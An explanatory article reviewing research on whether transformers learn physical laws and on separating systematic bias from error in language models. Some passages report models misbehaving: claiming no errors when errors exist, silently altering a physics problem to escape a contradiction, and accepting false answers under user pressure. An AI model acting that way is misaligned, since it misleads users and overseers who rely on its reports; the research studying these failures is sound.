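R-IB measures a model's inductive bias towards respecting states, and D-IB measures its bias towards distinguishing them. A model that labelled every sequence 1 would get a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB. Two different pads often share a label by chance, so the researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

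With five pads, all the trained models predicted legal moves every time. But the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, had an R-IB of only 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The researchers also used the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces. A transformer trained on records of games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but its R-IB was 0.70 and its D-IB was 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a transformer without that training. The trained model tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, and its training had required no other information about the board. But after fine-tuning to tell which colour had more pieces, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. A low score on the probe therefore doesn't mean that a model has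 learned nothing about the state.

### A transformer trained only on orbits

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units, into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters (weights) on 20 billion tokens to predict a planet's next position, much as a language model predicts the next word. The training data contained no text, so the model could not have learned Newton's laws from written descriptions.

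The model predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from predicting that the planets would stay still.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose target values were simple functions of this state. They compared its predictions with those of an "oracle", a program given the true state. The model often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar states.

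They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which should follow

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. To find out what law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the model's predictions.

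| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) | Includes distance? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) ÷ (1/r + m₂) | Yes |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | No |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | No |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Yes |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | No |

None of these makes physical sense. The second always gives a value between 0.54 and 1, so the force would vary by less than a factor of two. In the simulation, the planets' average distances from their stars ranged from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units, which alone should change the force by a factor of almost 20,000. Symbolic regression found the correct law in all five samples when it was given the oracle's predictions, so the task was possible.

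Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the differences between the formulas may not show this. Each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from the predictions of one fine-tuned model. If no short formula fitted those predictions, the search could easily have returned a different poorly fitting formula each time. On either interpretation, the model did not extrapolate by an inverse-square law.

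Predicting the force on a planet also requires its mass, which a model cannot work out from the positions because mass has almost no effect on the planet's path. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses do affect the motion. For this model, symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/e^r, a force that weakens with distance, but far too quickly. Between 1 and 10 astronomical units, it would fall by a factor of about 8,000 instead of 100.

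### The same question for general language models

The orbit model's failure is weak evidence about chatbots, because they have learned from physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues ran a separate, much smaller test on three chatbots: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models in the same way, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, they listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a star and gave the force at ten of them. They labelled these values "outcomes" without mentioning force, and the models had to fill in the values for the other positions.

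In the example they print, one known outcome is 0.00002908, at a distance of 26.99 astronomical units from the star. At the last position the distance is 25.62. A model that tried an inverse-square law would calculate

0.00002908 × (26.99 ÷ 25.62)² = 0.0000323.

Most of the models' predictions were poor. Symbolic regression confirmed this, though the formulas were simpler than those from the orbit model.

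The test used only five systems, and the failure has several possible causes. The models may not have recognised the outcomes as forces, or they may have guessed the law and then made mistakes in hundreds of calculations. Any of the three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so the result concerns whether a model applies a law it can state. The model with the implanted inverse-cube law also applied different laws to different requests.

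### Shorter inputs and continuous coordinates

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit model's failure to the form of its inputs. The model represents each of the 7,000 bins by a list of numbers that starts out random, so the lists don't initially show that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues took the trained model that Vafa's team had released and looked for a direction along which the lists lined up in the right order. The best direction had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit plotted from the lists broke up into four blurred clouds. They argue that a model without accurate positions cannot reliably calculate distances, let alone forces.

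Using simpler data, one-dimensional waves, they measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 ÷ D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate.

They then trained transformers on simulated orbits whose coordinates were given as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up from one prediction to the next until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training fixed this, and the models then predicted better than those with binned coordinates.

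Even so, the model did not fully adopt Newton's approach. When it could see 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the ellipse's dimensions and orientation with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. Like Kepler, the model seemed to fit an ellipse and continue along it. When the researchers limited it to the last two positions, the pattern reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

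The equation of motion suggests why. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A model given two positions has everything on the right-hand side except the acceleration, which is proportional to the force for a planet of fixed mass. It has to work out the acceleration from the planet's position relative to the sun, whereas a model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them.

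This is a good explanation of how a transformer can predict orbits without relying on the force. It also means accuracy is a poor guide to which law a model has learned, because the models with longer inputs predicted better than the "Newtonian" one.

It is less clear that the Newtonian model discovered anything. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew Newton's equation needs only two, so the design contained a hint about the law. Their simulated sun always had the same mass, so the model could not learn how force depends on mass. The linear probe shows only that the force can be read from the activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues had asked whether a model would use it in a new task.

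### Whether fine-tuning spoils the measurement

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to using fine-tuning as the test, because it alters the activations the test is supposed to reveal. When they replicated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning changed the later layers so that the model relied on constants such as mass and discarded quantities that vary along the orbit, including distance and speed. The loss of distance is consistent with the three formulas in the table that omit it.

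They instead fitted linear probes to the model's activations without changing the model, and report that the probes recovered inverse-square scaling on solar systems unlike those in its training. Across their experiments, the probes reached correlations above 0.90 with the true quantities, while fine-tuning could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. However, a correlation of 0.90 does not establish the exponent, because a force that weakened with distance somewhat faster or slower than an inverse-square force could also correlate strongly with the true one.

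Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. The networks predicted a simulated supernova explosion badly, and linear probes found little trace of its internal energy. After full fine-tuning, the average error in the energy estimates was only about 18%. The fine-tuning had apparently taught the networks something they had not already learned.

Vafa and colleagues decided against ordinary probes because a model may not use all the information that a probe can extract from it. Fine-tuning tests whether the model uses that information when it learns something new.

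The two replies also seem to conflict, since Liu and colleagues say that the orbit model lacks the accurate map it would need to calculate a force. But they tested only the lists of numbers that represent the bins at the input. Later layers probably build a better map, because otherwise the model could not predict positions so accurately.

The original experiment shows that a transformer can predict almost perfectly and still fail to extrapolate by the force law after ordinary fine-tuning. It does not show that the force was absent from the activations, or that transformers cannot learn it. Vafa told MIT that the team was asking whether models had learned such laws so far, not whether they could.

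### Laws that no textbook contains

A language model that solves a problem about real gravity may be recalling the answer from a textbook. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by simulating 22 worlds with invented laws, such as gravity with an unusual exponent or a force that periodically reverses. The model chooses where to place particles and receives noisy measurements of their paths. After several rounds of experiments, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion.

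To pass a world, a model needed a program whose squared error on new particles was below 10% of the variation in their paths, and an explanation that scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the explanations against criteria written by people. The table shows the two best of the 11 models tested and the best open model.

| Model | Average explanation score | Typical prediction error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts |
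|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |

GPT-5.5 had a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's prediction error but passed fewer worlds. The difference between their explanation scores is within the margin of error. The researchers got better evidence by varying the number of experimental rounds. GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving with more rounds, but its explanations and pass rate showed no significant improvement after the fourth. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on all three measures throughout. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on one kind of law early and then adjust the parameters.

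A Claude model graded the explanations, which could have biased the scores towards Claude. But the grader rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher when the models had two, four or eight rounds, and Claude's higher only at sixteen. Both models did worst in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible matter or an extra dimension.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described invented worlds in everyday language and asked models to infer the rules, restate them in a usable form and make predictions. In the hardest world, "Decay World", every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts, and none passed every stage.

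All 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 of them (38%) had the wrong size. The most common error was to assume that energy decayed and calculate the measured quantity from it. Suppose a weight on a spring swings 10 cm to each side. In Decay World, the swing should shrink by 1% per second, to 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. In ordinary physics, the energy of a spring is proportional to the square of the swing, so if the energy shrank by 1% per second, the swing would shrink by only about 0.5% per second and would still be 6.1 cm after 100 seconds.

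A model that states the 1% rule and then calculates in this way contradicts itself, and a test of only the direction of change would not detect the contradiction. The errors were also systematic, since the models fell back on the physics they had learned in training. In a simpler world, where force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, none of the 45 numerical predictions contained this error, but Gemini still inferred the ordinary law from the observations in four of its five attempts. Across the three worlds in the study, between 67% and 83% of the attempts with an error in content ended with the model reporting that it had found no errors.

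The pass rates themselves are less informative, because Zhang ran only five attempts per model in each world and failing a single stage failed the whole attempt. The rules also banned words such as "energy" and "friction", even in a sentence saying that energy or friction played no part.

### Sensor data that obey the law too well

Real measurements never fit a law exactly. In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) had GPT-5.2 write programs to generate data for a short-circuit experiment, and compared the output with data from a real circuit. One check used Ohm's law, by which resistance equals voltage divided by current. In the real data, the recorded resistance typically differed from this ratio by 0.00578 ohms. In the generated data, the difference was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is no more than a computer's rounding error.

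The program added noise to its measurements but then calculated the resistance by dividing the voltage by the current, so the three numbers had to agree. In a consistency check like the one for output per head, a residual that is always zero despite noise in the other values suggests that one number was calculated from the others and so provides no independent check.

The model had used the law correctly but had left out how an experiment produces data. Giving it the full experimental procedure did not solve the problem. The new data all lay below 0.3 volts, where the circuit behaves like an ordinary resistor, and did not cover the range in which its diodes limit the voltage.

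Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot generate valid data for experiments unlike those in their training, but they tested only one model on one circuit, which is far too little evidence. A person writing a quick simulation might well calculate resistance the same way.

### Removing a contradiction by changing the problem

When a model's reasoning reaches a contradiction, the model can correct the mistake or change the problem. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the second response "modeling drift". In one example, a ball slides along a horizontal rail and then down a quarter-circle of radius R into an electric field. The model overlooks the word "horizontal" and places the far end of the rail a height R above the start. It then derives v² = −gR, where v is the ball's speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This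 is impossible because the square of a speed cannot be negative. The model removes the contradiction by setting the electric field to zero instead of correcting the height.

The later steps can now agree with one another, but they describe a different problem. Removing a violation does not make the answer correct, as was also the case when models revised their readings of diffraction patterns.

Yang and colleagues trained small open models to avoid this. One reward was based on how well the model's description of the situation matched a correct one. Another was based on running its solution as a program and testing whether it obeyed physical laws. On PhysReason, a set of physics problems, the training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 30.0% to 47.9%, while the best alternative training method reached 37.1%. The gain suggests that misreading the situation had caused many of the errors, but it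 does not measure how often the models had altered a problem to escape a contradiction.

Some of the program tests changed a quantity given in the problem and checked whether the answer changed as it should. Anyone can test a chatbot the same way by changing a quantity in the question. For example, if a model has set the electric field to zero without stating it, doubling the field in the question will not change its answer.

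## How is systematic bias told apart from ordinary factual error?

Suppose a language model answers that a drug has no effect on blood pressure, although repeated trials have found that the drug lowers it. The model may underestimate the effects of drugs in general, but there are at least five other explanations, and the answer alone does not show which is right. Each explanation predicts different answers to other questions, so researchers test the explanations by asking the model more questions.

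### Six explanations for a wrong answer

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No wording, repetition or probe reliably produces the correct answer, and errors on similar items fall in both directions | Repeated sampling, paraphrase and probing together |
| Random variation | The same question gets different answers, some of them correct | Repeated sampling |
| Failure to express what is stored | A probe finds the correct answer in the activations | Probing |
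| Question wording | The answer changes with the phrasing | Paraphrase and reversed polarity (asking the opposite question) |
| Faulty or disputed yardstick | A newer or better measurement agrees with the model | Re-checking the source |
| Systematic bias | Stable errors lean in one direction, whatever the wording | Direction of errors across matched items |

More than one explanation can apply to the same answer. Ignorance is the hardest to prove, because the model might still answer correctly if the question were better. Researchers studying other explanations usually start by removing questions that the model may not be able to answer. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, kept a question only if the model answered it correctly in at least one of 20 attempts. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, required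 correct answers to two different wordings. Later errors on the remaining questions are unlikely to come from ignorance.

A model that encodes a fact but answers wrongly can appear to lack the information if nobody examines its activations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had six base models, which have had only pretraining, judge whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". Probes could read the truth of the negated statements almost perfectly from every model's activations, yet several models' answers made little use of it. The answers improved in the tuned versions of the same models. The base models' errors therefore came from failing to express information they had already encoded.

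### Squared bias and variance

For numerical answers, a standard formula separates stable error from random variation. If a model answers the same question many times,

mean squared error = bias² + variance,

where the bias is the average answer minus the measured value, and the variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. Suppose the drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points and the model's four answers are 12, 13, 13 and 14. The average is 13, so the bias is 3 and its square is 9. The variance is 0.5, and the mean squared error is 9.5. Nearly all of the error is stable, and averaging more answers would not remove it.

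A bias of 3 on one question is not yet a systematic bias. If the model's answers about another drug were on average 3 points too low, the squared bias would again be 9, but the two errors would point in opposite directions. The squared bias therefore needs a further split:

average of the items' squared biases = (average bias)² + variance of the biases between items.

Only a nonzero average bias across items is evidence of systematic bias. If two items have biases of +3 and −3 points, the average bias is zero, and the average squared bias of 9 comes entirely from variation between the items. If the biases are +5 and +1, the average squared bias is 13, of which 9 comes from the average bias of 3 points and 4 from variation between the items.

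*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) measured how much of models' error came from variance, usually by sampling at least 30 answers to each question. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned before answering, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones erred more consistently on easy questions but not on the hardest. A single wrong answer to a hard question is therefore especially weak evidence of bias.

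Measured values contain random error, which on average adds the square of their standard error to a model's mean squared error. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, subtracted this amount when comparing models' forecasts with the results of recent studies. With effects expressed in standard deviations of the outcome, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021 on all questions and, after the subtraction, 0.015 on the questions with a known standard error. The correction accounts only for random measurement error. If the published values are all too high, a model that gives the right values will still seem to underestimate them.

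### Sixty errors in two patterns

Suppose two models each classify 200 treatments as effective or ineffective. Half of the treatments are effective, and each model makes 60 errors, so both are right 70% of the time. The first wrongly labels 30 treatments effective and 30 ineffective. The second wrongly labels 45 effective and 15 ineffective.

A sign test asks how often a split this uneven would occur if each error were equally likely to fall in either direction. For n₁ errors one way and n₂ the other,

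z = (n₁ − n₂) ÷ √(n₁ + n₂).

The first model's z is 0, and the second's is 30 ÷ √60 = 3.9. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the second model's about once in 7,000 times.

Signal detection theory, which Laubrock also uses, expresses the difference in another way. It separates sensitivity, or how well a judge can tell two kinds of item apart, from the criterion, or how readily the judge gives one answer instead of the other. Let H be the share of effective treatments that a model calls effective, and F the share of ineffective ones that it calls effective. If Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

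sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F), and criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

The first model has H = 0.70 and F = 0.30, which gives a sensitivity of 1.05 and a criterion of 0. The second has H = 0.85 and F = 0.45, which gives a sensitivity of 1.16 and a criterion of −0.46. The models are about equally good at telling effective treatments from ineffective ones, but the second requires less evidence to call a treatment effective.

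### The same split without bias

An unbiased model can make more errors in one direction than the other if the test contains unequal numbers of effective and ineffective treatments. Suppose 150 of 200 treatments are ineffective and 50 are effective, and the model gets 30% of each group wrong. It then wrongly calls 45 treatments effective and 15 ineffective. Comparing error rates instead of counts, or testing equal numbers of effective and ineffective treatments, avoids this problem.

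Using equal numbers of effective and ineffective treatments does not help if one kind is harder to judge. Suppose a test has 100 of each, but people have written much less about the ineffective ones. The model knows nothing about 90 of the ineffective treatments and 30 of the effective ones, so it guesses at random on those. On average, it will call 45 ineffective treatments effective and 15 effective treatments ineffective. Comparing these error rates, 45% and 15%, would suggest a bias even though the model is only guessing. Repeated sampling can help, because random guesses should split about evenly over many attempts, while a biased model would keep calling treatments effective even when it knew nothing about them. A tester can also match each ineffective treatment with an effective one of similar difficulty, as a later section describes for economics.

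Clustered items make the sign test overconfident. Suppose the 60 errors concern 12 families of drugs, with five errors in each, and the model makes one mistaken assumption per family that sends all five errors the same way. There are then only 12 independent errors, split 9 to 3, and z falls to 6 ÷ √12 = 1.7. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in seven times. If errors within a family are only partly alike, with a correlation ρ, and each family has m of them, the tester can divide z by

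√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With ρ = 0.5 and five errors per family, 3.9 becomes 2.2.

Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used 1.35 million model calls but calculated the margins of error from at most 18 independent dilemmas. Vivalt averaged the errors within each research paper and gave every paper equal weight, so that a paper with many questions would not dominate.

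### ChatGPT and 719 research hypotheses

These distinctions matter when interpreting an easily quoted result about ChatGPT. *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT could judge 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals as true or false, repeating the same prompt ten times for each. The tests used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. Overall accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%, but accuracy on hypotheses that the original research had not supported was only 13.6% in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025.

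Random variation explains only some of the errors. In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Cicek says that for several hypotheses, the model answered "true" five times and "false" five times. But in both years, it was wrong all ten times on 13.9% of the hypotheses. In 2025, these hypotheses accounted for about 70% of all wrong answers.

The high proportion of supported hypotheses explains much of GPT-5 mini's 80% overall accuracy. The model scored only 16.4% on the unsupported hypotheses, so at least 76% of all the hypotheses must have been supported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%. Cicek and colleagues reduce the 80% to 60% to allow for guessing, but they assume a guesser would be right half the time. GPT-5 mini achieved at most about 16% of the possible improvement over always answering "true".

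The same figures imply that the model was right on at least 80% of the supported hypotheses, whatever their exact share, compared with 16.4% of the unsupported ones. Base rates therefore do not explain its tendency to predict support. Most articles supplied several hypotheses, so the errors are not independent, but the gap is too large for clustering to explain.

Cicek and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is predisposed to confirm what it reads. This is plausible, but a model with no tendency to agree would also answer "true" when in doubt if it had learned from published research that most hypotheses succeed. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate. In its example, the shares are 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points.

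The study results used to judge a model's answers are also uncertain. A study can fail to support a true hypothesis, for instance because it had too few participants, and Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify which hypotheses were true or false. Repeating an identical prompt cannot settle any of this. A tester would also have to ask about the opposite of each hypothesis, because a model that called both versions true would be agreeing with whatever it was shown.

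### Reversed questions

Personality questionnaires use the same method. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) gives the example of "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should accept the first statement and reject the second, while someone who tends to agree with everything will accept both.

Huang turns this comparison into two numbers, which for yes-or-no questions are

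stance = P(yes to the question) − P(yes to its opposite),

response bias = P(yes to the question) + P(yes to its opposite) − 1.

If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time when asked whether a drug works and 50% of the time when asked whether it fails to work, its stance is 0.4 in favour of the drug and its response bias is 0.4 towards "yes". The response bias would be zero if the two percentages added up to 100%.

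The result of this test depends on the baseline. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts in several forms, including "Do you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?", and concluded that in English the models lean towards "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. But comparing these two forms directly, using Braun's English counts, shows a lean towards "yes" in four of the five models. Out of 3,394 questions, Llama 3.3 70B said "yes" 1,289 times when asked whether it agreed and 3,125 times when asked whether it disagreed, which gives a response bias of 0.38 + 0.92 − 1 = +0.30. Three other models have biases between +0.20 and +0.28, and GPT-4o's is close to zero.

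Braun had instead compared each form with a neutral question offering two named options. All five models rejected the proposed statement more often in both forms than in the neutral question. This looks more like a tendency not to endorse the statement than a preference for the word "no".

Other studies also disagree about the direction. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "no" across the models it tested, generally weaker in larger and tuned versions. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Because an average can hide a lean, that paper calculates accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and questions whose correct answer is "no", then scores each model by the lower figure. Under an equivalent rule, GPT-5 mini would have scored 16.4%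 on the research hypotheses.

A model may lean towards "yes" because it favours the word, the option printed first, or affirming what the question proposes. Huang separated these causes by varying the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a response bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from favouring the word "no" and −0.21 from favouring the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on yes-or-no questions, at −0.08, but with A and B as labels it favoured the affirmative option by 0.42.

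The biases were largest on dilemmas where the model barely favored one answer, and almost disappeared where it strongly favored one. In a factual test, harder questions would therefore tend to show more response bias, which a tester could mistake for bias about the subject being tested. Huang's dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the experiment measures the effect of the format, not factual error.

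### Support, challenge and pressure

In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of asking a model to confirm or disprove a claim. In each prompt, they stated a user's belief, asked for reasons and evidence for or against it, and then asked a yes-or-no question. They ran each prompt ten times on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano.

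Following the instruction led to the correct answer in half of these prompts and to the wrong one in the other half, so a model that ignored the instruction would still match it 50% of the time. On the angles of a triangle, the models matched it 75% of the time. Even if they were always right when the instruction led to the correct answer, they must have answered wrongly in half of the other prompts. By the same calculation, they answered wrongly in at least 36% of such prompts on whether gravity makes objects fall and at least 26% on whether DNA carries genetic information. Switching from medium to high reasoning effort made no systematic difference.

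When the prompt stated the user's belief without an instruction to support or challenge it, the answers on these three facts showed no significant tendency to agree. The large effect may therefore reflect following instructions more than factual error. A model told to challenge a view may treat answering "no" as part of the task, and some answers about triangles defended "no" by pointing out that the angles do not add up to 180 degrees on curved surfaces. The evidence on facts is also narrow, because each subject had only one fact, and the significance tests treated 480 replies per topic as independent although they came from eight prompts.

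De Marez and colleagues studied direct pressure to accept a false answer. They gave 56 open models, with up to 32 billion weights, a choice between a true and a false answer and measured the truth margin,

S = ln[P(true answer) ÷ P(false answer)].

A model that gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the false one 0.2 has a log-odds margin of 1.39. If a user's remark lowers the margin by 1, the true answer is still more likely. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the margin is only 0.41, and the same reduction makes the false answer more likely. Equally strong pressure therefore overturns weakly held facts more easily.

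The models changed 17% of their answers when a hesitant user endorsed the false answer, and 55% when given an argument attributed to an expert. They changed fewer than 1% when given social details about a user who endorsed no answer, such as that the user was a professor, so the false endorsement caused the changes rather than the user's status.

Dutta and colleagues repeated such pressure over up to four turns, on factual questions that the models had first answered correctly in two wordings. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 accepted the false answer in 89.7% of cases, and the 9-billion-parameter version did so in 55.4%. In a separate test with a single turn of pressure, twelve alternative phrasings lowered the rate by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model.

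The models may still have been able to answer correctly. After accepting a false answer, Llama 3.2 3B was right in only 16 of 46 cases when asked again in the same conversation. When the researchers replaced that conversation with the original question and a neutral reply, it was right in 42. A tester who recorded only the first result might have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

### Newer models

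Nobody appears to have repeated the test of 719 hypotheses on newer models. The closest work is Vivalt's forecasts, in which models read plans for 36 studies, mostly economics experiments, and predicted the sizes of the effects. The studies' results had come out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. On the most recent results, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, well below the 0.040 from always predicting no effect and the 0.035 from using the average of the other papers. Claude Fable 5 did nearly as well, at 0.024.

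A model that expected every treatment to succeed would be unlikely to do this well. But Vivalt asked for a number instead of a verdict on a statement, and about a different field, so the improvement may come partly from the question. Testing one model on the same studies with both kinds of question would help check this.

The wording of a question still affects how often models agree with the user. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Ending the question with "right?" instead of asking it neutrally raised agreement by 4 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol and by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. But when the user said they had already settled on a name, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points. Newer models seem to resist a particular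 phrase more than they resist the user's preference.

The apparent resistance also depends on which neutral question is used for comparison. Across all the models, questions ending in "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 points compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", but by only 1.4 points compared with a question that named both options. Parikh's choices have no correct answers, so these figures do not measure how often newer models would endorse a false scientific claim. Huang found some form of response bias in all 23 configurations tested, including those of Claude Opus 5, although that model's biases were small when it reasoned at maximum effort.

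### A diagnostic procedure

A researcher who suspects a systematic bias could proceed in this order:

1. **State the suspected direction in advance.** Decide what would count as an error in each direction, and what result would count against the suspicion.
2. **Check the yardstick.** Confirm the date, uncertainty and replication of every finding, and remove disputed items before seeing the model's answers. Dutta and colleagues kept only 457 of 690 items after such an audit.
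3. **Match the items.** Use equal numbers with each correct answer, pair them by difficulty, and draw them from many separate topics.
4. **Vary the question.** Ask every question in several paraphrases and in reversed form, change the order of the options, and leave out hints about what the user believes. Where possible, also ask for an answer in the model's own words.
5. **Repeat each version in new conversations.** About 30 answers per item are enough to estimate its bias and variance in most cases. Average over the wordings, and report separately the items whose answers change with them.
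6. **Look for unexpressed knowledge.** If the weights are available, train a probe on other items and apply it to the stable errors. If not, try a different answer format or allow more reasoning.
7. **Test the direction.** Compare the two error rates, then run a sign test on the stable errors with each topic, not each answer, as the independent unit.
8. **Re-check both errors and correct answers.** Have someone who does not know the model's answers review the sources for a sample of each. Reviewing only the errors could excuse the model's mistakes but would never reveal a correct answer that the yardstick had wrongly approved.
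9. **Repeat the test on new items.** Choose them by the same rules, and keep the predicted direction fixed. If the lean disappears, the original items probably produced it.

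## Do errors about economic findings lean in one political direction?

Economic policy is a good test of whether a model's errors lean politically, because opposing political views often predict different results and published studies report what happened. If a government raises the minimum wage, supporters of free markets expect firms to hire fewer workers because labour costs more. Supporters of government intervention expect employment to hold up, for example because better-paid workers spend more. A model whose wrong answers mostly follow one side's predictions may have a political bias, though the same pattern can arise if the questions that side gets wrong are harder or more common. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested 20 models on such disputes.

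### Building the test

The questions come from *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark by largely the same team. The team used GPT-5 mini to extract 10,490 cause–effect pairs from 2,595 empirical papers in eight leading economics and finance journals. Each pair has a published sign, which shows whether the cause significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. Three economics professors checked 206 pairs and judged the sign correct or mostly correct in 97.6% of them.

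To find the politically contested pairs, the researchers asked four language models, from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, which sign the pro-government and pro-market sides would each expect. The majority answers for the two sides differed on 1,056 pairs, about a tenth of the total. The published sign matched the pro-government expectation on 507 of these (the pro-government items), the pro-market expectation on 371 (the pro-market items), and neither on 178. The models under test predicted the sign from the cause, the outcome and a short description of the setting.

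Lee and colleagues used two measures of lean:

accuracy gap = accuracy on pro-government items − accuracy on pro-market items

directional error score = 100 × (errors with the pro-government sign − errors with the pro-market sign) ÷ all errors

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pro-government items right and 70 of 100 pro-market items. Its accuracy gap is 80% − 70% = +10 percentage points. Of its 20 errors on the pro-government items, 15 give the pro-market sign and 5 say "no effect". Of its 30 errors on the pro-market items, 24 give the pro-government sign and 6 say "no effect". The directional error score is (24 − 15) ÷ 50 = +18%. A positive value on either measure indicates a lean towards the pro-government view.

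### Results for the 20 models

The table gives the averages and the results for some individual models. Closed models are available only through their developers' services, while anyone can download the weights of open ones.

| Model | Correct on pro-government items | Correct on pro-market items | Accuracy gap (points) | Directional error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 closed models, average | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3% |
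| 7 open models, average | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2% |

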